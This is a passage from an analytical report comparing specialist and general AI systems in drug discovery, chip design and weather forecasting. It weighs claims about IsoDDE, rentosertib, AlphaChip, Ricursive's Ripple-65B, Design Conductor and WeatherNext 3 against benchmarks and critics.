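Drug companies hold large collections of unpublished structures and binding measurements, and a system trained on these could be very hard to copy. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to such data before publishing its results, so outsiders can't tell how much the data helped. According to the *Nature* article that Scientific American republished, Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said that the company's work with partners uses other versions of IsoDDE with different data sources. Gabriele Corso, who helped to develop Boltz-2, doubted that private data had mattered much, because his team was still making progress with public data.

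Later events give Corso some support. OpenDDE appeared in July 2026, five months after Isomorphic's report. Its developers used only public sources and no measured structures from after September 2021. It correctly fitted 70.0% of the antibodies in FoldBench. If both teams scored the test in the same way, OpenDDE closes about four-fifths of the gap between AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE. Its developers call this "IsoDDE-level" accuracy, which slightly overstates it.

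OpenDDE does much worse with ordinary drugs. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) tested several open models and AlphaFold 3 on 90 drug-like molecules from the least familiar cases. AlphaFold 3 placed 29% of them correctly and OpenDDE 16%. Isomorphic reported a similar score for AlphaFold 3, 23.3%, on a somewhat different selection, so it doesn't seem to have tested the older model unfairly. No open model in the test came close to 50%. Private data, an undisclosed method or a larger budget could each explain the gap.

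Money seems to help in this field. In *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), the OpenDDE team compared six models and found that those with more training did better at fitting antibodies, though each further increase helped less. The paper acknowledges that differences in design and data also affected the results. OpenDDE's Pairformer is three times as wide as AlphaFold 3's and needs about nine times as much computing. Its training ran mostly on 400 graphics processors, which many drug companies could afford.

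Extra computing also helps after training. When IsoDDE made its predictions from 1,000 random starting points, its rate of highly accurate antibody predictions rose from 39% to 59%. OpenDDE shows a limit to this approach. When it made hundreds of attempts at each of a set of new antibodies, at least one attempt was right for nearly 90% of them, but the program's first choice was right far less often. A better way of choosing among its answers might improve it more than a larger network would.

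### From a good prediction to a medicine

A molecule that fits its target protein perfectly can still fail as a drug because it poisons the liver, breaks down before it reaches the diseased tissue, or blocks a protein that turns out to have little to do with the disease. Only trials in people can show whether a molecule has these problems. Superhuman drug discovery would mean finding safe and effective medicines more reliably or faster than the best human teams.

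None of Isomorphic's molecules had entered a trial by mid-November 2026. In January its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, moved the expected date of the first trial from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026, as Buntz reports. In its November funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) mentions positive results from preclinical work (tests in the laboratory and in animals) but doesn't name a drug or give a date for the first trial.

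Insilico is further ahead. Its AI software identified the protein TNIK as a possible cause of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and another of its programs designed a drug, rentosertib, to block that protein. In a trial of 71 patients, those taking 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. This is encouraging, but the trial mainly tested safety, and it split its patients among a placebo and three dosing schedules, so each group had fewer than 20 people.

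Rentosertib is now in a Phase III trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) gives a target of 320 patients, who will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose in September 2026. Insilico calls this the first Phase III trial of a drug designed with generative AI.

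Zasocitinib is even closer to approval, and some people count it as an AI-designed drug. Takeda reports trials with nearly 3,000 patients, in which about 70% had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, and expects a decision from the American regulator in the first quarter of 2027. But the companies that designed it, Nimbus and Schrödinger, relied heavily on physics-based simulation. Schrödinger makes FEP+, the program that Isomorphic claims to have beaten. If zasocitinib counts as a success for AI, it is a success for an older kind of specialist software. If an AI-designed drug must be one that a trained model proposed, rentosertib has the most advanced result.

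Rentosertib's history also shows how little of the total time a design program can save. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026), the company took about 18 months to get from choosing the protein to choosing a molecule for preclinical tests. It reached that point in early 2021. The doctor leading the Phase III trial expects approval three to four years after the trial starts if all goes well, which means 2029 or 2030. The whole process would then have taken ten or eleven years. An AI system that did the 18 months of work in an afternoon would have shortened the process by only about a seventh.

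Neither a general model nor a specialist one can make a 52-week trial much shorter. A general model can draft the paperwork for regulators and search hospital records for suitable patients. A specialist model might choose molecules that are less likely to fail. If it doubled the success rate, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, but each drug would still take years.

This delay also makes superhuman drug discovery hard to recognise. Suppose an ordinary company has a 10% chance of success with each drug, and Isomorphic has 20%. With 17 programmes each, Isomorphic could expect three or four approvals, but the ordinary company would get three or more about a quarter of the time by luck. Even a very good result around 2035 therefore wouldn't prove much. A specialist or general model could be better than any human team for a decade before anyone had the evidence.

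### General laboratories in biology

The makers of general models have mostly entered biology by building hybrids. In August 2025 OpenAI described GPT-4b micro, a small version of its general model GPT-4o further trained on protein sequences and other biological data. The start-up Retro Biosciences used it to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells, and the two companies reported that the new versions produced more than 50 times the usual level of stem-cell markers in laboratory dishes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested in Retro and so had a financial interest in the result.

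Google and Yale University took a similar approach that October with C2S-Scale, built on Google's small general model Gemma. They converted measurements of gene activity in single cells into text that a language model could process. The model predicted that the cancer drug silmitasertib would make some tumour cells easier for the immune system to detect under certain conditions, and experiments on human cells supported the prediction. As with the railways' vibration recordings, somebody had to make the measurements and convert them before the model could use them.

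Anthropic has gone further in selling its general model directly to researchers. Claude for Life Sciences, also from October 2025, connects the model to laboratory software and databases of scientific papers. Buntz's magazine, *R&D World*, has since reported that Anthropic and the drug company Novo Nordisk expanded their work with Claude, including in drug discovery.

The company made its most ambitious claim in biology on September 23, 2026, when it announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. (Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions.) A research group in Copenhagen objected, telling *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

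If the group is right, Claude started from evidence that people had gathered, and the discovery is much weaker evidence of what a general model can find by itself. Claude could still have contributed by connecting the group's findings with other work. To divide the credit fairly, an outsider would need a full record of what the researchers gave the model and what they already believed. The dispute resembles the one over GPT-5 and the Erdős problems, in which the model had found existing papers. Anyone could read those papers, but in biology the important evidence may be in one group's unpublished notes.

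Even if Anthropic's account is entirely correct, finding an enzyme is different from designing a drug. General models seem most useful at the start of drug discovery, when researchers read thousands of papers and guess which protein to investigate. They could plausibly become superhuman at that task before specialist models do, since much of what people know about diseases exists as text. Predicting how a new molecule will bind to the chosen protein still requires a specialist model.

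### What Isomorphic's agents add

Isomorphic Labs may already be combining general and specialist AI. It wrote in November that it combines its simulation models with "powerful proprietary agents" that reason over complex biological systems, but it didn't say whether the agents run on a general language model. Alphabet owns Gemini and is one of Isomorphic's main investors, so Gemini would be an obvious choice, but Isomorphic could have trained its own model.

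Such an agent might read everything published about a disease and suggest a protein to block. It would use IsoDDE to predict where a drug could attach, propose fifty molecules, have IsoDDE rank them, change the best five and try again. In February, Isomorphic said its human drug designers used IsoDDE every day. An agent would take over some of their planning and could work through far more possibilities.

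If the agents do run on a general model, Isomorphic's whole system is a hybrid by the definitions used here, even though the company works only on medicines. If Isomorphic's figures are right, the superhuman part is IsoDDE, the specialist component. Chemists could still use it to predict binding without the agents, as they did before. The agents could still discuss the disease and suggest proteins without IsoDDE, but they would have to guess which of two molecules binds more tightly.

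The balance could change, because a laboratory that builds general models can create the same combination by adding specialist tools. OpenDDE's licence lets anyone use it commercially, so Anthropic could let Claude run it today. That would give Claude good predictions for antibodies and rather poor ones for ordinary drugs. If open models catch up for ordinary drugs too, a general model with free tools might do most of what Isomorphic's system does, and Isomorphic would have to rely on its private data, laboratory work and patents.

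## Chip design

Chip designers, unlike drug companies, can test most of a design in simulation before the chip is made, so an AI system for chip design gets quick feedback, much as AI systems for mathematics do.

### The stages and who pays for them

Designing a chip takes roughly six steps:

1. Architects decide what the chip should do and how to divide the work among its parts.
2. Engineers describe each part in code, usually in a language called Verilog. This register-transfer level (RTL) code specifies what every circuit does at each tick of the chip's clock.
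3. Verification engineers run the code in simulation and look for mistakes.
4. Synthesis software converts the code into a list of small components and the connections between them.
5. Engineers and software choose a position for each component and draw the wires, a stage called place and route.
6. The team checks timing, power and manufacturing rules, then sends the layout file to a factory. Engineers call this last act tape-out.

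Bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). Verification often accounts for more than half of the cost, because a mistake that survives until tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars. A tool that halved the cost of verification would therefore save about $100 million on a single chip design.

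Chip makers are the obvious buyers of chip-design tools. Nvidia's engineers use billions of hours of computing a year to test their designs, according to Express Computer's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design, powered by NVIDIA* (2026). Cloud companies that design their own chips need the same tools, and so does OpenAI. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to bring a chip called Jalapeño to tape-out, and that the industry spends more than $80 billion a year on design labour.

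Most of these companies buy their design software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens, all specialists with long experience of AI. Synopsys introduced a tool based on reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026). By 2024, Synopsys and Cadence were reporting hundreds of chip designs completed with their AI tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*.

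Access to data also favours companies already in the industry. Firms keep most real designs private, and Huxiu considers lack of access to them the main barrier to newcomers. General models have been trained on plenty of published Verilog, but very little of it describes a modern commercial chip.

### How AlphaChip places components

Google's AlphaChip, first described in 2020, does part of the fifth step by placing a chip's macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. Placing them well shortens the wires, which can make the chip faster and reduce its power use.

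AlphaChip treats placement as a game. It starts with an empty grid and puts down one macro at a time. A simpler program then arranges clusters of the smaller components around them and calculates a cost:

cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how many wires need the same space. The reward is the negative of the cost, so training makes the network more likely to repeat choices that led to good layouts. But the reward comes only at the end, so if a layout with 133 macros turns out badly, the network gets no direct information about which of its 133 moves was the mistake. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing a lot of practice to learn.

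AlphaChip can apply what it learns on one chip to another. Google trained it on 20 blocks of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the company's AI chips. On a public processor design called Ariane, a version without this training needed 48 hours to come close to the result the trained version produced in six.

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls AlphaChip's layouts superhuman. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, three of AlphaChip's creators, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), report that Google used 10 of its layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and that its advantage over human experts grew. In a blind internal test in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. Against another, it won on 15, lost on one and tied on four. Goldie and colleagues say software licences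 prevent them from publishing the full comparison.

### Whether it beat people and older software

Other engineers have disputed these claims for years. A group inside Google argued in 2022 that simulated annealing, a much older method, did better. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeps most improvements and accepts some bad changes early to avoid getting stuck. An independent committee at Google found that the group's experiments didn't support its conclusions. In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's public code and found that human experts and simulated annealing beat it in most cases. *Nature*, which had published the AlphaChip paper, investigated the criticisms and in 2024 added clarifications without withdrawing anything.

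Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team hadn't run their method properly. The team then repeated the work, and the current version of its paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), addresses most of the objections.

| Objection to the 2023 test | What the critics changed |
|---|---|
| AlphaChip had no practice on other chips | They used the version that Google had trained on 20 TPU blocks |
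| Only 26 processes gathered experience, compared with Google's 512 | They used 256 |
| Training stopped too early | They doubled it from 200 to 400 rounds |
| The circuits used old manufacturing technologies | They added 7-nanometre versions |

They still used eight graphics processors where the *Nature* paper had 16, but Google's researchers had said eight was enough. On the one test circuit that Google has published, their AlphaChip runs scored better than Google's own (0.761 compared with 0.787, where lower is better), so they are unlikely to have run the program badly.

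The table gives their results for the 7-nanometre version of BlackParrot, a public processor design with 220 macros. The timing shortfall is the total amount by which signals arrive late across the design, so lower is better.

| Method | Wire (metres) | Timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, trained by Google | 8.88 | 1,449 | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 7.27 | 425 | 10 hours |
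| RePlAce, academic software | 6.72 | 590 | 12 minutes |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 6.10 | 240 | 39 minutes |
| Human experts | 6.52 | 357 | Under 12 hours |

AlphaChip used 36% more wire than the human experts and 45% more than Cadence's software. On Ariane, a smaller design, its 7-nanometre layout used 14% less wire than the human one but had worse timing. Simulated annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in seven of nine combinations of design and technology, but AlphaChip had better timing in more than half of the nine.

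Goldie and colleagues had also complained that the critics compared AlphaChip with commercial software released years later, so Cheng and colleagues ran three versions of Cadence's placer on Ariane. The layout from the oldest version, from the 2019 series, used only 4% more wire than the newest version's and still beat AlphaChip's by 13%.

AlphaChip's reward is based on a cost score for each layout, which may explain much of its poor showing. On BlackParrot, its layout had a lower cost score than the human experts' layout, 0.908 against 1.186, yet the human layout produced the better chip. In a sample of 30 AlphaChip layouts, the score had a rank correlation of 0.40 with final wire length and less than 0.1 with timing. All 30 layouts came from one design and already had low scores, which tends to weaken correlations. Still, a program could become superhuman at lowering this score without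 becoming superhuman at designing chips.

The program's speed matters less than critics sometimes suggest. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, the BlackParrot run would cost about $1,900 with AlphaChip and $31 with simulated annealing. Both sums are trivial for a chip that costs $400 million, so a company would pay the difference for a slightly better layout.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. AlphaChip's creators built their careers partly on it. Kahng is the senior author of RePlAce, and another prominent critic, Igor Markov, worked for Synopsys. Google could settle the argument most easily by publishing results on public designs. Communications of the ACM requested such results from Google for its article *Updates Spark Uproar* but didn't get them.

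AlphaChip may still work better for Google than it did for its critics. Google trained it on TPU blocks and uses it to place more of them, while BlackParrot may be too different for that training to help. The TPU team also had little reason to accept inferior layouts for a product worth billions. But outsiders can't confirm that AlphaChip does better than Google's engineers on Google's chips, and even if it does, that is a weaker achievement than beating the best people and software everywhere.

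### Ricursive and its language model

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip work, left Google, later worked at Anthropic and then founded Ricursive Intelligence. At its launch in December 2025, Ricursive Intelligence (2025) announced $35 million in funding at a valuation of $750 million. Less than two months later, Ricursive Intelligence (2026) announced another $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, from investors including Nvidia's venture arm. CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* points out that the company had raised $335 million without a commercial chip or a public benchmark result.

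The founders want to automate every stage of design. Engineers usually split a chip into dozens of blocks and improve each one separately, but Ricursive says its system works on the whole chip at once. Goldie argues that cheaper design would also create new markets. If a chip takes a year or two to design, a company can order only a few. If it takes a week, the company could order one for a single kind of headset or spacecraft, according to her remarks in Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). Ricursive also hopes that better chips will train better AI models, which will then design better chips. If this works, a specialist company could help superhuman general models arrive sooner.

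By early November 2026, Ricursive had trained a large language model from scratch to run its design platform. It kept that model private but released a general-purpose variant, Ripple-65B Preview, for anyone to download. In Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*, the company gives these figures:

- The model has 65 billion parameters.
- It trained on 12 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
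- Research and development cost $32 million in total, including experiments and later training.
- It scored 80.52 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of programming and other work at a computer's command line.

The usual estimate of pretraining compute multiplies the parameters by the tokens and then by six, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 65 × 10^9 × 12 × 10^12 ≈ 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP

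That is twice as much compute as the DNA model Evo 2 used, less than a quarter of GPT-4's total and about 1% of Grok 4's. The $32 million is plausible. Ricursive reports using 40% of its chips' theoretical speed. If it used Nvidia H100s at $3 an hour each, the pretraining run would have cost about $10 million, leaving $22 million for everything else.

The test score is harder to interpret. Ricursive compares Ripple only with other American open-weight models, the best of which, Reflection Beam, scored 80.1. TerminalBench 2.1 has 89 tasks, according to Vals AI, so Ripple's lead over Reflection Beam is equivalent to less than half a task. The comparison leaves out Chinese open models and all closed models. An undated post by the software company Backboard gives scores of 83% to 84% for agents running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which were no longer the newest models by November.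 Ripple seems close to the closed models of a few months earlier, at least on this test. Ricursive's announcement gives no chip-design results.

The specialist in this case arguably needed general ability. AlphaChip, the best-known specialist in chip design, can place macros, but it can't read a specification, write Verilog or work out why a simulation failed. Those tasks account for much of a chip's cost, and they require language, programming and some understanding of what a customer wants. AlphaChip's creators evidently concluded that better placement wouldn't be enough.

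The other reading is that a specialist can now afford to develop general ability itself. Ricursive spent less than a tenth of its funding on Ripple, which it could do partly because others had published their methods. It started from the training recipe of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and claims to have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of programming skill by up to 16 times. A frontier laboratory's much larger budget matters less if a start-up can get nearly the same skill for $32 million. A specialist trained from scratch would also be less disadvantaged in programming than the cost of Grok 4 suggests.

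The evidence fits both readings, though the low cost applies only to a model somewhat behind the frontier. Ricursive also may not have needed to build its own model, since it could have adapted an open one for less or rented Claude. To show that owning a model helps, it would have to run its platform with its own model and with a rival's, then compare the chips. If the rival's model produced better chips, the $32 million would look more like a high price for keeping customers' designs private.

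### Agents that write and test chips

General models are most useful in the stages where the design is still code. Krishna and colleagues at the start-up Verkor built Design Conductor, an agent that runs on frontier models and operates chip-design software. In 2026 they gave it 219 words of requirements for a simple processor, and twelve hours later it had produced, without further help, layouts that a factory could in principle use.

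The agent first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it. It then wrote each part in Verilog, along with a test, and compared the whole processor with a trusted simulator. When their results differed, it searched the recorded signals for the cause. In one case, the cause was that the processor was still carrying out instructions it should have skipped after a jump. Once the tests passed, the agent used timing reports to speed up the circuits.

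The processor runs at 1.48 gigahertz, below the required 1.6, and performs about as well as a cheap Intel chip from 2011. Nobody had manufactured it when Kundu described it in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*. The layout uses an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, so a real factory would need a different version. Textbooks have explained this kind of processor for decades, and the language models were probably trained on many of them. The achievement is that the agent completed every step, since the design itself is unremarkable.

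Krishna and colleagues report that the agent sometimes treated Verilog as ordinary software, in which instructions run one after another, although the parts of a circuit work at the same time. It once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster chip. Krishna and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the large amount of software in the models' training, which would make them a case of negative transfer. But the same training taught the agent to write tests and the short programs it used to find bugs, so learning to program probably helped much more than it hurt.

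People still chose the design through requirements that specified a five-stage processor and limited the average number of clock cycles per instruction. Without that limit, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues expect experienced architects to remain essential.

Other projects divide the work differently. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set goals and approved changes, GPT models or Claude Opus 5.5 coordinated the work, and a smaller Qwen model did most of the implementation. The agents ran 115 simulations and tested some designs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. In August 2026, the start-up Architect Labs announced a chip that it said AI had developed almost entirely. The company had raised $24 million two months earlier from investors including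 Jeff Dean, AlphaChip's senior author (Dina, 2026, *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*).

Google has used a general model to improve its own chips too. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose many changes to a program, tests them and builds on the best. It found and removed some unnecessary bits in the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit that Google's engineers had already refined. The engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked and included the change in an upcoming TPU. However, Google acknowledged that its ordinary synthesis software, an older specialist tool, had independently found the same saving.

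The established firms are combining general and specialist AI. Cadence's ChipStack agent runs on Nvidia's Nemotron language models and can work with OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Synopsys has announced seven specialised agents that work alongside customers' own models (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Huxiu reports that Synopsys is also developing a chip-design model with OpenAI. In these systems, a language model proposes a change and conventional software checks it. The software firms can switch to a better language model if one appears and keep their customers, so they may profit from progress in general AI as much as the AI laboratories do.

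### Where the superhuman claims are credible

| Stage | Best current evidence | Credible claim to superhuman performance |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Agents make poor choices that experienced designers would avoid | No |
| Writing RTL code | Agents write simple processors in hours | In speed on small designs, not in quality |
| Verification | Software firms claim large savings in time | Not yet |
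| Placing macros | Cadence's placer uses less wire than human experts | Yes for wire length, but not for timing |
| Specification to layout | One agent completed a processor with 2011-level performance | No |

Of the stages of chip design, placement has the strongest case for superhuman ability, and that case rests on specialist software. Cadence's software used less wire than the human experts in all nine of Cheng and colleagues' comparisons, though it had better timing in only two. The experts came from IBM and two universities and spent less than 12 hours on each design, so a larger team might have done better. The case for AlphaChip depends on Google's private results. General models barely compete at this stage. Design Conductor used OpenROAD, an existing set of specialist programs, for placement, and there would be little benefit in having a language model choose thousands of coordinates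 itself.

Verification offers the largest potential savings, but the evidence is poor. Cadence says its agent can cut a five-week testing cycle to less than a day. Tom's Hardware cautions that all such figures come from software firms or their customers, who measure different things against different starting points. Cadence's figure also measures speed, not how many bugs the agent finds. A fair test would hide known bugs in a large commercial design and count how many the agent and an experienced team each found, but companies rarely share such designs with outsiders.

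## Weather prediction

Weather forecasters have the open data that chip designers lack. Public agencies have released decades of uniform atmospheric records, and anyone can train a model on them. Specialist models trained this way now beat physics-based forecasting on most routine measures, and no language model predicts the numerical values nearly as well.

### How a learned weather model works

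Conventional forecasting software divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of physics to predict how air, heat and moisture will move. It first needs an estimate of present conditions at every grid point. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave many gaps, so forecasters fill them by combining the measurements with a recent forecast to produce an estimate called an analysis.

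The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund, has done the same for past weather. Its ERA5 dataset reconstructs the atmosphere hour by hour over many decades. A neural network can learn from these records how one state of the atmosphere usually leads to the next, without being given the equations.

Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, describe Google's newest model of this kind. They trained it on ERA5 for the years 1959 to 2015 and mostly on newer ECMWF data after that. It makes a forecast in four steps:

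1. The model receives the state of the atmosphere over two successive six-hour periods, along with recent satellite images.
2. It predicts the next six hours.
3. The program feeds that prediction back in and asks for the following six hours. Sixty rounds give a 15-day forecast.
4. The program repeats the whole process with different random noise until it has 64 forecasts, which show how uncertain the weather is.

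Each round builds on the last, so early mistakes carry forward and forecasts get worse with time.

In training, the developers compare the model's predictions with what the records show happened next. Their measure of error is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = average distance between forecasts and outcome − ½ × average distance between forecasts

Suppose a model gives equal chances to 10°C and 14°C, and the temperature turns out to be 12°C. Both values are wrong by 2 degrees. Two random draws from the forecast differ by 2 degrees on average, half of which is subtracted, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. A model that predicted 14°C with certainty would score 2. If the temperature had been 14°C, the certain forecast would have scored 0 and the evenly split forecast would still have scored 1. A model therefore scores best when it is as confident as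 its accuracy justifies.

WeatherNext 3's training scores each place and hour separately, so the model can score well without producing a believable map. Some of its rain maps contain faint hexagons, the shape of its internal grid, and its temperature forecasts for weather stations can jump every six hours. Rasp and colleagues find that these faults mostly disappear from statistics such as the median of the 64 forecasts, the kind of output many users need.

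### Why a weather specialist is cheap to build

The final training run for Google's GraphCast (2023) would have cost less than $90,000 at list prices. Such a small run was enough partly because of the quality of the data. ERA5 gives the same quantities on the same grid for every hour, so a developer has little to clean or convert. By contrast, the bridge-inspection company in the earlier example needs recordings from several railways, which might each use different sensors.

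Forecasts are also easy to score. A developer can test a new design on a past year of weather, or run it live and know within days how accurate it was, while a drug company may wait a decade to learn whether a drug works. The model also always receives a grid of numbers and returns another, so it doesn't need to understand vague requests.

Governments paid for the satellites, balloons and supercomputers behind ERA5, and a specialist weather model would be very expensive if its developer had to pay for them. But the makers of general models can use the same free data. Google could have added ERA5 to Gemini's training data. It built a separate system instead, which suggests that it expected a specialist to be better or cheaper, though outsiders can't tell whether it also tried training Gemini on ERA5.

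### From GraphCast to WeatherNext 3

According to Google, GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's best single physics forecast in over 90% of test cases. Its successor GenCast (2024) produced a range of forecasts and beat ENS, ECMWF's equivalent set of physics forecasts, on over 96% of targets. These percentages count wins of any size, however tiny, and depend on what the testers chose to measure. Google Research (2023) noted that energy producers care about wind and sunshine, while emergency teams care about the path of a cyclone, so no single score can identify the best forecast.

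WeatherNext 3, released in September 2026, predicts surface conditions for every hour on a 0.1-degree grid, with squares about 11 kilometres wide. Its grid is as fine as that of ECMWF's physics forecasts, while earlier leading AI models had coarser ones. It also makes a new forecast every hour, while most global models make one every six hours. ECMWF's latest analysis is at least six hours old when forecasters can use it, but satellite images arrive within about an hour. The hourly updates give two to three hours of extra warning for rain.

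The table gives the main results from Rasp and colleagues. WeatherNext 2 is the previous version, and AIFS ENS is ECMWF's own learned model.

| What they measured | Compared with | Reduction in error (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature at weather stations left out of training | ENS (physics) | Up to 40% |
| The same | WeatherNext 2 | Up to 30% |
| Rain, checked against satellite estimates | ENS and WeatherNext 2 | Up to 60% |
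| Rain, checked against US radar | ENS and WeatherNext 2 | Up to 30% |
| Rain, checked against rain gauges | ENS and WeatherNext 2 | Up to 10% |
| Conditions higher in the atmosphere | AIFS ENS | About 10% in the first week |
| The same | WeatherNext 2 | About 5% |

The "up to" figures apply to the first days of a forecast. The 60% for rain is the least convincing, because the satellite estimates used to check it were also used to train the model. The gain is much smaller when measured against rain gauges, which are a more independent check. The 40% for temperature probably overstates the improvement the public would notice, because Rasp and colleagues corrected the physics forecasts only for differences in height, while weather services have long used statistical corrections to fit such forecasts to local stations.

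The 5% improvement higher in the atmosphere is the smallest figure but may be the most impressive. It means that a forecast stays equally accurate for about six hours longer. Forecasting has traditionally gained about a day per decade, so a gain of six hours would normally take about two and a half years. This one took little more than a year.

The evidence comparing WeatherNext 3 with an American forecasting model comes from Operational WeatherBench, a live ranking run by the start-up Brightband. Rasp and colleagues made no such comparison. Insider.gr's *Google* reports that WeatherNext 3 leads the ranking, ahead of physics-based forecasts from ECMWF and the US National Weather Service, but gives no margins. Google calls the ranking independent. Brightband is itself a weather AI company, as Gear Live's *Google’s WeatherNext 3 Redraws the Forecast Every Hour* (2026) points out, so it has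 no obvious reason to favour Google. The ranking covers everyday weather, and Brightband tests extreme weather separately.

### Hurricanes and record-breaking weather

Google has also tested its models on tropical cyclones. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* in August, gives results for storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, the model's three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and size were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

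This result has some bearing on whether breadth or focus produces more ability. Forecasters normally used coarse global models to predict where a storm would go and detailed local ones to predict how strong it would get. Google trained one model on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of almost 5,000 storms, and it did better at both tasks. It used a grid of 28-kilometre squares, which experts had thought too coarse for predicting strength, and Google DeepMind says it doesn't fully understand why this works. The broader model was therefore better within weather, but the same physics applies to a storm and the winds that steer it, so positive transfer between them is much less surprising than transfer from legal documents to weather prediction would be.

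The US National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that in 2025, Google's model predicted Atlantic storm paths slightly better than the centre's official forecasts 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it was better 48 to 120 hours ahead. The official forecasts come from experts who can consult all the leading models, which in 2025 included AI models for the first time. Outperforming these experts is therefore a harder test than outperforming older software.

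The main American physics model, the GFS, performed poorly that year. Its five-day forecasts for Hurricane Melissa were off by more than 500 miles on average, according to a meteorologist quoted by Gizmodo. Google's lead has continued. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that up to September 6, Google's model had the most accurate path forecasts in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific, again ahead of the official forecasts.

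These checks aren't wholly independent of Google, because its *Nature* paper was co-written by Cangialosi, Martinez and James Franklin, the retired forecaster who supplied the 2026 figures. But the error in a storm's predicted path is measured as the distance between its forecast and actual positions, which leaves little room for favouritism.

Physics-based models still do better on some measures:

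- **Storm strength several days ahead.** In the eastern Pacific in 2025, regional physics models predicted wind speed better than Google's model for 60 to 120 hours ahead. Google's was the best single model for shorter periods there, and the best in the Atlantic.
- **Record-breaking weather.** Gear Live describes a study led by Zhongwei Zhang that tested GraphCast and two other learned models on about 246,000 heat, cold and wind records from 2020. They underestimated both how often records fell and by how much, compared with ECMWF's physics model.

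A Rice University study, also described by Gear Live, tested two learned models, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, on about 200 cyclones. The models predicted the cyclones' paths well but sometimes produced realistic-looking wind patterns that broke the laws of physics. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI models also tend to underestimate a storm's strength.

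None of this work tested WeatherNext 3, which may do better. Still, a model that learns from past weather has few examples of record-breaking extremes, while the equations of physics apply to them as much as to ordinary weather. A specialist model can therefore be superhuman on nearly every ordinary day and still be less accurate than a physics-based model during extreme weather, when forecasts matter most. Rasp and colleagues left extreme rain for future work because such events are too rare to score reliably.

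Learned models also still need physics models. Google's WeatherNext 3 starts each forecast from an ECMWF analysis, its most important input, and ECMWF needs a physics model to produce that analysis.

### Who pays for weather models

According to Google DeepMind, tropical cyclones have caused $1.4 trillion in damage over the past fifty years, an average of $28 billion a year. Better warnings that prevented 1% of that damage would save $280 million a year, about 3,000 times the cost of GraphCast's final training run. A private company would find it hard to collect much of this saving because people share warnings freely, but governments would still have reason to pay for better warnings.

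ECMWF now runs a learned model, AIFS, as an official service alongside its physics model. The first version made one forecast at a time, and a later version, AIFS ENS, makes a set of them. Rasp and colleagues compared AIFS ENS with Google's models over six weeks in July and August 2026. AIFS ENS was clearly behind WeatherNext 3, but about level with WeatherNext 2 on near-ground temperature and only slightly worse on wind. WeatherNext 2 was little more than a year old, so on these measures a public agency was about a year behind Google. The test was short, but it suggests that learned models would have overtaken physics models fairly soon even if Google had never worked on them.

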